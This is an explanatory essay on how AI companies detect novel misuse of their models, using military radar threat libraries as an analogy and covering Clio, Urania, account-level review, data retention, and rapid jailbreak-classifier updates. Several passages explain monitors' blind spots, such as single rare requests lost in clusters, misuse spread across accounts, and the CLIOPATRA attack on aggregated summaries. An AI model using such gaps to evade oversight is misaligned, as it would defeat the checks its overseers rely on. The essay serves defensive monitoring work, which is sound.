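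However, false alarms often share a cause. In the earlier example, each of the office printer's harmless overseas backups may raise an alarm. If the 1,000 false alarms came from 100 harmless causes with ten alarms each, the officer would have 102 groups to check, of which two would be real. The workload would fall by 90 per cent, but 98 per cent of the groups would still be false. Grouping can therefore save a lot of time even when it doesn't make the next alert more likely to be real. For the AI company, the saving would depend on whether unusual conversations fall into groups that a reviewer can safely judge together.

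Staff can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when hackers are rare, but that ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead.

An invented example shows why waiting might help. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a hacker, and each day the detector flags half of the hackers and 5 per cent of everyone else. A user flagged on one day has about a 1 per cent chance of being a hacker. If flags on different days are independent, the chance rises to 9 per cent after two flagged days in a row and 50 per cent after three. But only one hacker in eight would be flagged three days in a row, and would by then have had three days to do damage. Waiting works better against a long campaign than against an attack that needs only one answer from an AI model.

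A post from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, revisits Axelsson's argument and recommends more accurate logs and more finely tuned detections. Better logs could help with any kind of attack by giving reviewers more information. Tuning helps less with novel threats, since engineers usually need to know what an attack looks like before they can tune a detector to it.

NORAD has since made its alerts cheaper to resolve. Its staff now check websites where hobbyists and organisations track their balloons, which they never did before February 2023. In April 2024 they used one of these sites to identify an unknown object and contacted its owner without sending up any aircraft. Armstrong told Schogol that NORAD was detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week. Firing one $400,000 missile at each would cost about $250 million a year, whereas looking them up costs almost nothing. A hostile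 operator could also list a balloon on such a site, so a match is good evidence, but not proof, that an object is harmless.

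## What else can be done with unmatched inputs?

Besides alerting someone to an unmatched conversation or deleting it, an AI company can store it and search it again when it learns of a new threat. It can also have people read a random sample of these conversations, group similar ones and review the groups, look for patterns across everything one account does, or give certain topics a slower and stronger check. Most of these options take less staff time than checking every unusual conversation, but they all involve keeping or analysing the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

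### Searching old records

Retrospective search means storing inputs that matched no signature and checking them again when a new one arrives. Researchers did this to date zero-day attacks, using Symantec's log of downloaded files.

Suppose that on 1 October somebody reports a new jailbreak that relies on an unusual phrase. The company could search September's conversations for the phrase. The search would come too late to stop the model's answers, but staff could read them to find out how much help the users had received, and ban the accounts that used the phrase.

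A search can go back only as far as the company's records do. Under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Its stated reason is to analyse related requests together, but the records would also allow a retrospective search.

The attacks in Symantec's log had lasted a median of eight months before disclosure, much longer than 30 days. If different people each used a secret jailbreak once, at a steady rate over eight months, 30 days of records would contain only about an eighth of the cases. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if its automated systems have flagged them, but that does not help with conversations they missed.

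### Reading a random sample

A random sample of conversations does not depend on anyone's idea of what misuse looks like. Each conversation is equally likely to be selected, so a new kind of misuse is as likely to turn up as an equally common old kind. The sample also gives an estimate of total misuse, which a count of alerts cannot provide.

Random sampling can miss serious misuse because it is rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no harm. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5 per cent, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the reviewers cannot rule out a rate that high. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful ones daily.

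In the earlier example, 40 of the 10 million daily conversations were harmful and matched no known pattern. Reviewers would have to read about 750,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of those 40.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
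| 4 in a million | About 750,000 | 25,000 |

If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations they read, they have to read twice as many to find the same number. Random sampling is good for measuring common misuse, such as spam, but a poor way to find a single person designing a weapon.

### Grouping similar conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-step system that Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude without staff reading the conversations.

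1. A small Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, as in a similarity search. An algorithm called k-means then groups similar lists. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
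3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.
6. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

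For example, in one conversation from a public collection, a user asked for a caption for a video about marketing a small business. Clio put the request in a group about social media captions, within a broader group about digital marketing. If each group contains about 100 conversations, an analyst can read 1,000 group titles instead of 100,000 conversations.

When Anthropic is looking for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers can read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a Clio group alone.

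### What Clio found

Some of the misuse was visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

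Anthropic ran Clio on 500,000 conversations to look for misuse that its classifiers had missed. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed, and the researchers compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high scores but few flags indicated possible gaps in the classifiers.

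In one such gap, the classifiers often failed to flag sexually explicit text when the user asked Claude to translate it. They also flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison also showed that some groups with many flags were harmless, including those about job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

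These discoveries are useful, but they concern fairly common misuse that Claude could already recognise. The researchers treated Claude's scores as the correct answers. The scores agreed well with human judgements on 200 conversations, but a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed would not have shown up as a disagreement.

### How Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy

Anthropic tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations it had generated on 20 ordinary topics. Clio sorted 94 per cent correctly, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which may also have made the test conversations worse.

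In both tests, Clio received the list of correct topics and sorted its own groups under them. The scores therefore do not measure how well it would find a topic nobody had listed. The researchers also let Clio invent all its own topics and judged the results sensible, but gave no accuracy score for them.

Staff also checked real conversations, judging 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate and finding that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

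That 3 per cent matters little for a map of common uses, but it could easily include a novel threat. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, however poorly it fits. If a group contains 99 conversations about growing mushrooms and one about growing a dangerous microbe, its title may mention only mushrooms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

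Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so processing all 10 million in the earlier example would cost about $5,000 a day. At that price, a company that uses a model to read conversations has much less need to sample them. But the model would also miss some kinds of misuse, so people would still need to check some of the conversations it classified as harmless.

### What followed Clio

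Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with the tool. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only group descriptions and counts. When a study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to the team that deals with misuse. Outsiders' studies can therefore reveal misuse that staff had not thought to look for.

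Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to overstate minor problems. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. About 10 per cent of conversations cover several topics, but each is placed in only one group, so a harmful request could go unnoticed among harmless ones. The groups are useful for finding leads, but a company that wants to know how often something happens should count it directly.

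Google researchers have developed a version with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published result. In its simplest form, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 10 per cent chance without your conversation could have at most about an 11 per cent chance with it.

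Urania extracts keywords from each conversation, groups the conversations, and adds random noise to the keyword counts before choosing the most common keywords, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares Urania with other private methods. Researchers have since applied Urania to image requests to Google's Nano Banana, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

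Under differential privacy, one conversation can hardly affect the result, which protects a patient but also an attacker who asks once for a new kind of weapon. Urania could reveal a spam campaign spanning thousands of conversations, but its privacy guarantee prevents it from reliably revealing a single case of severe misuse.

### Reviewing a whole account

A request to click a button on a website might come from somebody testing the site, or from a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. No classifier could tell which from that request alone. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for patterns such as click farming when Claude operates a computer.

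A model summarizes each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can write a report on everything an account has done. The report puts the account in a harm category and cites the exchanges that best support its conclusion. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited exchanges and a random selection of others.

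The model is given a written list of harms and instructed to also flag anything plainly harmful that the list does not cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. This is good evidence that a monitor can go beyond its written rules, although explosives are an obvious danger that the model already had information about. Reviewers rated 96 per cent of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to judge harm and 98 per cent complete enough. They did not measure how many harmful accounts the system missed.

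A report on a whole account can also combine weak evidence, as in the earlier example of a user flagged on several days in a row. But requests that share an innocent cause add less. A professional security tester might send ten suspicious requests during one job, and these would be much weaker evidence of misuse than ten unrelated requests.

Account-level review cannot help much with misuse that needs only one request. It also misses patterns that an attacker spreads over many accounts, which Clio is better at finding. Anthropic has used both methods, together with classifiers, to look for harms that its standard detection had missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that investigators also get leads from outside partners and public sources, so they can review an account that no monitor has flagged.

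### Sending risky topics to a stronger check

Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, whether or not they looked harmful. Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. When groups looked suspicious, Anthropic ran Clio again, read some individual conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

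This works like the topic check on GPT-6 Astra, except that the stronger check runs after the model has answered, so it can take longer and look at many conversations together. The election review, however, found no dramatic new threat. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

A topic filter can greatly reduce the number of conversations people must read to find a harmful one. Suppose a filter selects 1 per cent of the 10 million daily conversations, including 30 of the 40 harmful ones. The harmful share rises from 4 in a million to 300 in a million, so reviewers would need to read about 10,000 conversations, instead of 750,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. A company could also afford to run a much stronger model on all 100,000 selected conversations. At 10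 cents each, this would cost $10,000 a day, compared with $1 million to check everything.

The other ten harmful conversations would get no extra check. To choose the right topics, a company needs to know roughly where the danger lies, but not what form it will take. It could cover some of the remaining risk by sampling a few conversations on other topics.

### The case against keeping the data

Recording an unfamiliar radar signal for later study does not intrude on anyone's privacy, but a conversation with an AI model may describe an illness, a debt or a failing marriage. In a test on 5,000 raw conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10 per cent contained information that could identify an individual, a small group or a particular organisation.

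The privacy objection is stronger for unmatched conversations than for flagged ones. A flag gives the company some reason to suspect the user, but if nothing has matched, the company is keeping the conversation in case it later finds a reason. Users who know this may avoid asking about sensitive subjects, even if no employee ever reads what they write. Until the company deletes the records, thieves can steal them, courts can order the company to hand them over, and future management could use them for something else.

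Some organisations cannot easily let an AI company store their data at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that many regulated businesses have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. AI companies' current rules reflect some of these differences.

| Service | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Conversations for as long as "reasonably necessary"; if the user deletes one, it leaves Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
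| Claude, standard access for software developers | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law |
| Claude, most capable models | Prompts and answers for 30 days, with temporary exemptions for some businesses |
| OpenAI, developers with zero data retention | No prompts or answers after it has processed the request |

Anthropic's rules for Claude are in *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and its policy on covered models. OpenAI's rules are in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

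Zero data retention is available only to eligible business customers. A June 2026 Anthropic rule overrode zero-retention agreements for its most capable models because some attacks, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, are visible only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports businesses' objection that they could not use the models with sensitive information.

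### Short storage, restricted access and aggregation

Anthropic first responded to the privacy objection by limiting storage and access. It deletes most of the data after 30 days, and by default no employee can read it. A small set of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These measures greatly reduce the number of people who might see a conversation. But customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow its own rules, and the short storage period limits retrospective search.

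Aggregation protects privacy in a different way, because analysts see only descriptions of groups. In Anthropic's test of Clio, the share of text with identifying information fell from about 10 per cent in the raw conversations to 1.5 per cent in the summaries, and none of the final group descriptions failed the privacy check. In 2026 Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results of the outside studies, but they could not.

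In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) show that this protection can fail against an attacker who adds conversations to the data. They tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history from the group descriptions in up to 65 per cent of cases, and automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

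Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the planted conversations would have to be included in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, taken at a time the attacker did not know in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that access for outside researchers gives more people the motive and knowledge to try, and that the audit did not consider this. The experiment shows that the method has a weakness, but not that anyone could easily exploit it on the live system. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in each published group, which should improve privacy but will also hide more of the rare behaviour.

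This dispute is about results that outsiders can see. Clio's searches for misuse leave out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, so privacy depends mainly on restricting which employees have access.

Both companies are now trying to monitor business customers without holding their data. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero retention judge each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who use the system must set up storage that they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

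Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity across sessions and accounts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it has no stored conversations from that use to search or sample.

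Anthropic's system sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff can investigate without any Anthropic employee reading the conversations. That should work well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer's managers were responsible for the misuse, since they could ignore the alert.

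## How quickly can a new threat be added to the library?

The US Air Force's official target is to release an emergency change to a threat library within 24 hours, counted from when somebody has noticed the threat and confirmed that the library needs changing. Experts told RAND in 2021 that such a change could take weeks or months even in the best case, but that estimate covers a different period.

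An AI company can add a new threat in fewer steps, because it runs its monitors on its own computers and doesn't have to load anything onto aircraft. But it also has to notice a new kind of misuse before it can start on a fix.

### The Air Force's four steps

Suppose the new version of the hostile radar in the earlier example has just appeared. Its pulse interval is 540 microseconds, and the library's range ends at 520. The Department of the Air Force divides updating the library into four steps: detecting the change, determining its impact, reprogramming, and delivering the result.

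Detection can start with intelligence agencies, which collect foreign radar signals, or with aircrew who report after a mission that their equipment behaved unexpectedly. Computer programs compare the collected signals with known ones and flag any that look new. A reprogramming centre, which writes the mission data, can then ask intelligence analysts whether a reading of 540 microseconds reflects a real mode of the radar, but it can start work before they answer.

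Engineers next determine how the change affects each type of equipment. One receiver might miss the new radar, while another with a wider stored range still identifies it. The centre may decide to do nothing, change tactics, rewrite the mission data or software, or modify or replace hardware. It also sends flying units a message describing the problem and recommending what to do in the meantime. Pilots could be told to avoid unidentified signals near 9.35 gigahertz before anyone updates the library.

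To reprogram the library, staff might add an entry for intervals from 530 to 550 microseconds. A laboratory test should reveal that this entry also matches the harbour radar at 545 microseconds, if the test includes that radar. Staff also check that the new file works with ground crews' equipment. In an emergency, they send out the file first and do this compatibility check afterwards.

Finally, the centre puts the file on a classified network. A higher command authorises units to load it but does not order them to. A commander decides which software the aircraft will carry, and ground crews then load the file.

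A reprogramming centre works around the clock on emergency changes. The target for urgent changes is 72 hours from confirmation, unless the command and the centre agree on a longer time. Routine changes go into the next scheduled update. The US Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) set a target of 10 days for urgent changes and listed couriers and the US mail among the ways to deliver them.

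### How long the steps took in 2021

Vedula and colleagues asked people who did the work how long each part took in the best, average and worst cases. The best case was an emergency change to the mission data for a single radar or jammer. The average case was what they normally experienced at work, and the worst case combined low priority with several delays, such as a broken computer or an absent specialist.

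| Stage | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process the recording | A few seconds | A few seconds | A few minutes |
| Analyse the signal | Immediate, or 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share and store the results | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Gather and study intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
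| Write the mission data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These figures are estimates from interviews, and the Air Force has changed its methods since, but they still indicate where the time went. On average, studying the emitter and writing the mission data together took about seven months, while processing, sharing and loading took less than four days. Collection was the least predictable stage, because it depends on the enemy switching on the radar when a suitable sensor is nearby.

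Countering some threats requires changing the aircraft's own software, which takes much longer than changing its mission data. For the F-16, an older fighter, writing the new software took an average of 12 months and testing it took another 12. Programmers therefore sometimes put a workaround in the mission data that makes the existing software respond correctly. This gives pilots some protection sooner, but the workaround may conflict with a later software update.

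DOT&E estimated in its 2017 report that the F-35's reprogramming laboratory would need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified mission data load for the aircraft's operational trials. It blamed the long timeline on cumbersome software tools, outdated or incomplete laboratory hardware and the late arrival of the aircraft's new software. The estimate covers a full load, which combined several data files and had to work with a new version of the aircraft's software, so it is not the time needed to add one radar.

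The acceptable delay depends on the threat. Vedula and colleagues think a year or more may be fast enough for an old radar that rarely changes, and weeks or months for a more important one in peacetime. Against an advanced radar that changes its signal during a battle, they think updates would have to arrive in minutes or less. The average times for studying an emitter or writing mission data were all far longer.

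### Why a faster step may not help

Suppose intelligence agencies find ten new signals a month, analysts can study four, and the test laboratory can check three. The Air Force therefore delivers three updates a month.

If a new tool doubles the analysts' speed from four signals a month to eight, the laboratory can still check only three. The testing queue then grows by five signals a month instead of one, and pilots get no more updates than before. The tool would help only if the laboratory also expanded, or if the analysts used their extra time to choose the three most dangerous signals.

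Vedula and colleagues expected improvements in one step to cause delays in another. Better collection, for example, would lengthen the queue for analysts or computer simulations. Different teams update different aircraft and compete for some of the same staff and equipment, so one new radar can create work in several queues at once. The researchers also doubted that automating every step would be enough to cut the whole process to minutes, because automation would not supply missing intelligence or remove the need for safety checks.

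An emergency change can go ahead of other pending changes, which helps when a threat is known to be serious. A novel threat may not get that priority, because the people who set priorities may not yet know how dangerous it is.

Even a finished update doesn't help if the unit doesn't load it. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which updates electronic warfare systems across the Air Force, gave an example in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). At Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise, a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was not in their library and "lost" several aircraft. Specialists in Florida sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit did not know it had arrived, flew without it and lost again. The unit then loaded the file, and the following day went better.

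Koslov's story is good evidence that a file can sit unused after every earlier step has worked. It is weaker evidence of how much the file helped, because by the third mission the pilots also had two days of practice against the same threat.

### The three-hour target

Koslov said in 2023 that the Air Force had been updating F-15s and B-52s every three months, and he set a "moonshot" target of three hours. By June 2024, he said, the wing was meeting that target for more than half of the roughly 70 systems it supports (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*).

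This would be much faster than the 2021 estimates, but the two sets of figures cover different parts of the process. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, named after the exercise in which the wing tested its faster process, counts the three hours from when the wing receives intelligence about the threat, so it excludes the time needed to collect the signal and get it to Florida. That can be a serious delay, since Koslov said in 2023 that front-line units could not send back terabytes of data fast enough.

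Koslov did not name the systems that met the target, so it is unclear whether the F-35's mission data was among them. Many of the systems are harder to update because of unusual features, and Koslov warned that the wing would need more resources to work this fast at the scale of a war.

There is some separate evidence of progress on the F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* cites a Navy announcement that a squadron in the wing had helped halve the production time for the Marine Corps' F-35 files, saving "days". If half the production time amounted to days, the files were probably taking days or a few weeks to produce by then, rather than months. But Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, would not say how long the whole cycle took.

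Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing had, in some cases, halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms. These waveforms are signals designed to disrupt an enemy's systems, so the figure does not measure how quickly the wing can add a new radar to a library.

### Retraining a model between flights

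F-35s patrolling near Russia's border after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine met a threat much like the one in the invented example. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose fighter wing took part, said a jet had failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian air defence system, even though intelligence reports said one was there. Andrle thought the SA-20 might have been using a war reserve mode that nobody had recorded. According to an Air Force Times account quoted by TWZ, the F-35 flagged the object, and ground staff updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft.

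This case is also some evidence against the claim that the F-35 hides whatever it cannot identify. At least once, the aircraft collected signals from an emitter it could not identify and brought them to people's attention. However, the account does not describe the symbol on the pilot's display, and the crews already had reason to look for an SA-20.

In Project Overwatch, Lockheed Martin tried to make this kind of update much faster. An AI model on an F-35 flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada helped identify emitters that the aircraft might otherwise have confused, and showed the results to the pilot. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model on them "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

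The retraining took minutes, but Lockheed Martin did not disclose how long it took to get the data from the aircraft and return the updated model, so the total time is unknown, as TWZ points out. The company's announcement also gives no accuracy figures. These would need to cover both old and new emitters, because a model can get worse at recognising familiar signals as it learns new ones.

Labelling would probably be harder in a war. Engineers at a test range can usually find out which radar was transmitting, but analysts studying an enemy signal may need weeks to work out what produced it. If they mislabel the signal, fast retraining will spread the mistake sooner. Lockheed Martin also described the flight as informing future development, not as a fleet-wide rollout of the model.

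An aircraft that could learn a new threat during a mission would not need to send data back to the laboratory first. In 2024 Koslov thought equipment that could do this by itself was still a few years away. Training a model takes more computing power than a fighter can easily carry, and one aircraft may not receive a new signal often enough to learn it.

### Adding a new jailbreak to an AI monitor

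How quickly an AI company can add a new threat depends on the kind of monitor. Staff can add a phrase to a word list or a rule to a judge model's policy without retraining anything. A classifier needs new training examples, and the company may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of adapting a model's defences after seeing a few examples of a jailbreak strategy. All five began by having a language model write many more jailbreaks like the examples. The most successful method then used these to retrain a classifier that checks requests.

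Given one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For new variants, the factor was more than 15. If an attack originally worked 48 per cent of the time, cutting its success rate by factors of exactly 240 and 15 would leave 0.2 per cent for the familiar version and 3.2 per cent for the new variant.

The second figure matters more in practice because an attacker whose method stops working is likely to change it. A factor of 15 is impressive for a single example, but the variants were related to strategies the researchers had shown the classifier. The experiment began with attacks already recognised as jailbreaks, so it suggests that a company can fix a known problem quickly, but it did not measure how soon the company would notice a new one.

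A quick fix can also make a monitor worse at handling other inputs, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one jailbreak family to a detector for the Mistral model. A company should test an updated monitor on old attacks and harmless requests before using it, as a reprogramming centre should test a new entry against the harbour radar.

The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 gives a rough idea of how long a company needs to add a new threat. Anthropic restored access with a new classifier 22 days after releasing the model, so the fix took about three weeks at most, including testing. As a stopgap, Anthropic had suspended access for most of that time, which kept anyone from using the jailbreak on the public model but also cut off everyone who used the model for harmless work.

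Updating is harder if people run the model on their own computers, because the company can publish a better monitor but can't make them install it. The unit at Red Flag accidentally failed to load its new file, but someone misusing a downloaded model would leave the monitor out on purpose.

### Passing on a warning

A threat that one aircraft or company detects may be new to many others. Koslov wanted the wing to use recordings from its most advanced aircraft to update all kinds of aircraft, including those that had never encountered the threat. The wing also shares data with allies, and British and Australian squadrons that prepare F-35 files work at the same base in Florida.

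AI companies have a channel for similar warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The form of the warning affects how quickly another company can use it. The exact text of a jailbreak can go straight into a test or a word list, and a set of examples can help retrain a classifier. An activation probe is much less portable because it depends on one model's internal workings. A description of the technique may be the most useful form to share, since each company can generate its own examples from it, as Peng and colleagues did.

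Sharing warnings between companies also has risks. A warning that contains a working jailbreak would help an attacker who obtained it, and examples from real conversations may include private information. Companies can reduce both risks by sending a description instead of the original conversation, but the recipient then has to do more work to check whether its own model is vulnerable.

### Fast fixes and late notice

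Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, and the company notices it after 30 days. By then people have used it 1,500 times. They will use it another 9,000 times if the fix takes 180 days, but only another 150 times if it takes three days.

| Time to notice | Time to fix | Uses before notice | Uses during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 180 days | 1,500 | 9,000 | 10,500 |
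| 30 days | 3 days | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
| 10 days | 180 days | 500 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 days | 3 days | 500 | 150 | 650 |

The faster fix prevents 8,850 uses, but 1,650 still happen. About 91 per cent of those happen before the company notices anything, so even an instant fix would not prevent them.

If a company notices the jailbreak 20 days earlier, perhaps because another company warned it, it prevents 1,000 uses whether its fix is fast or slow. That reduces total uses by less than 10 per cent with the slow fix and by about 61 per cent with the fast one. As companies get better at updating their monitors, early notice therefore accounts for more of the remaining possible improvement.

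The speed of the fix matters more if the jailbreak becomes public when the company notices it. If use then jumps to 500 a day, a fix that takes three days allows 3,000 uses in total, half of them after the company notices, and one that takes 180 days allows 91,500. Bilge and Dumitras found that cyberattacks on a flaw could increase enormously after it was disclosed, so a company still needs to be able to respond quickly.

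In late 2024, Fenner's priorities for the Air Force's wing were similar. Fenner most wanted a tool that would automatically pick out new or unusual signals from the data that aircraft bring back, and said this "would be a huge win". After that, Fenner hoped for equipment that could find such signals in flight and send them ahead, so that analysts could start work before the aircraft landed. Fenner had seen some promising products for speeding up the work, but was "not sold yet".
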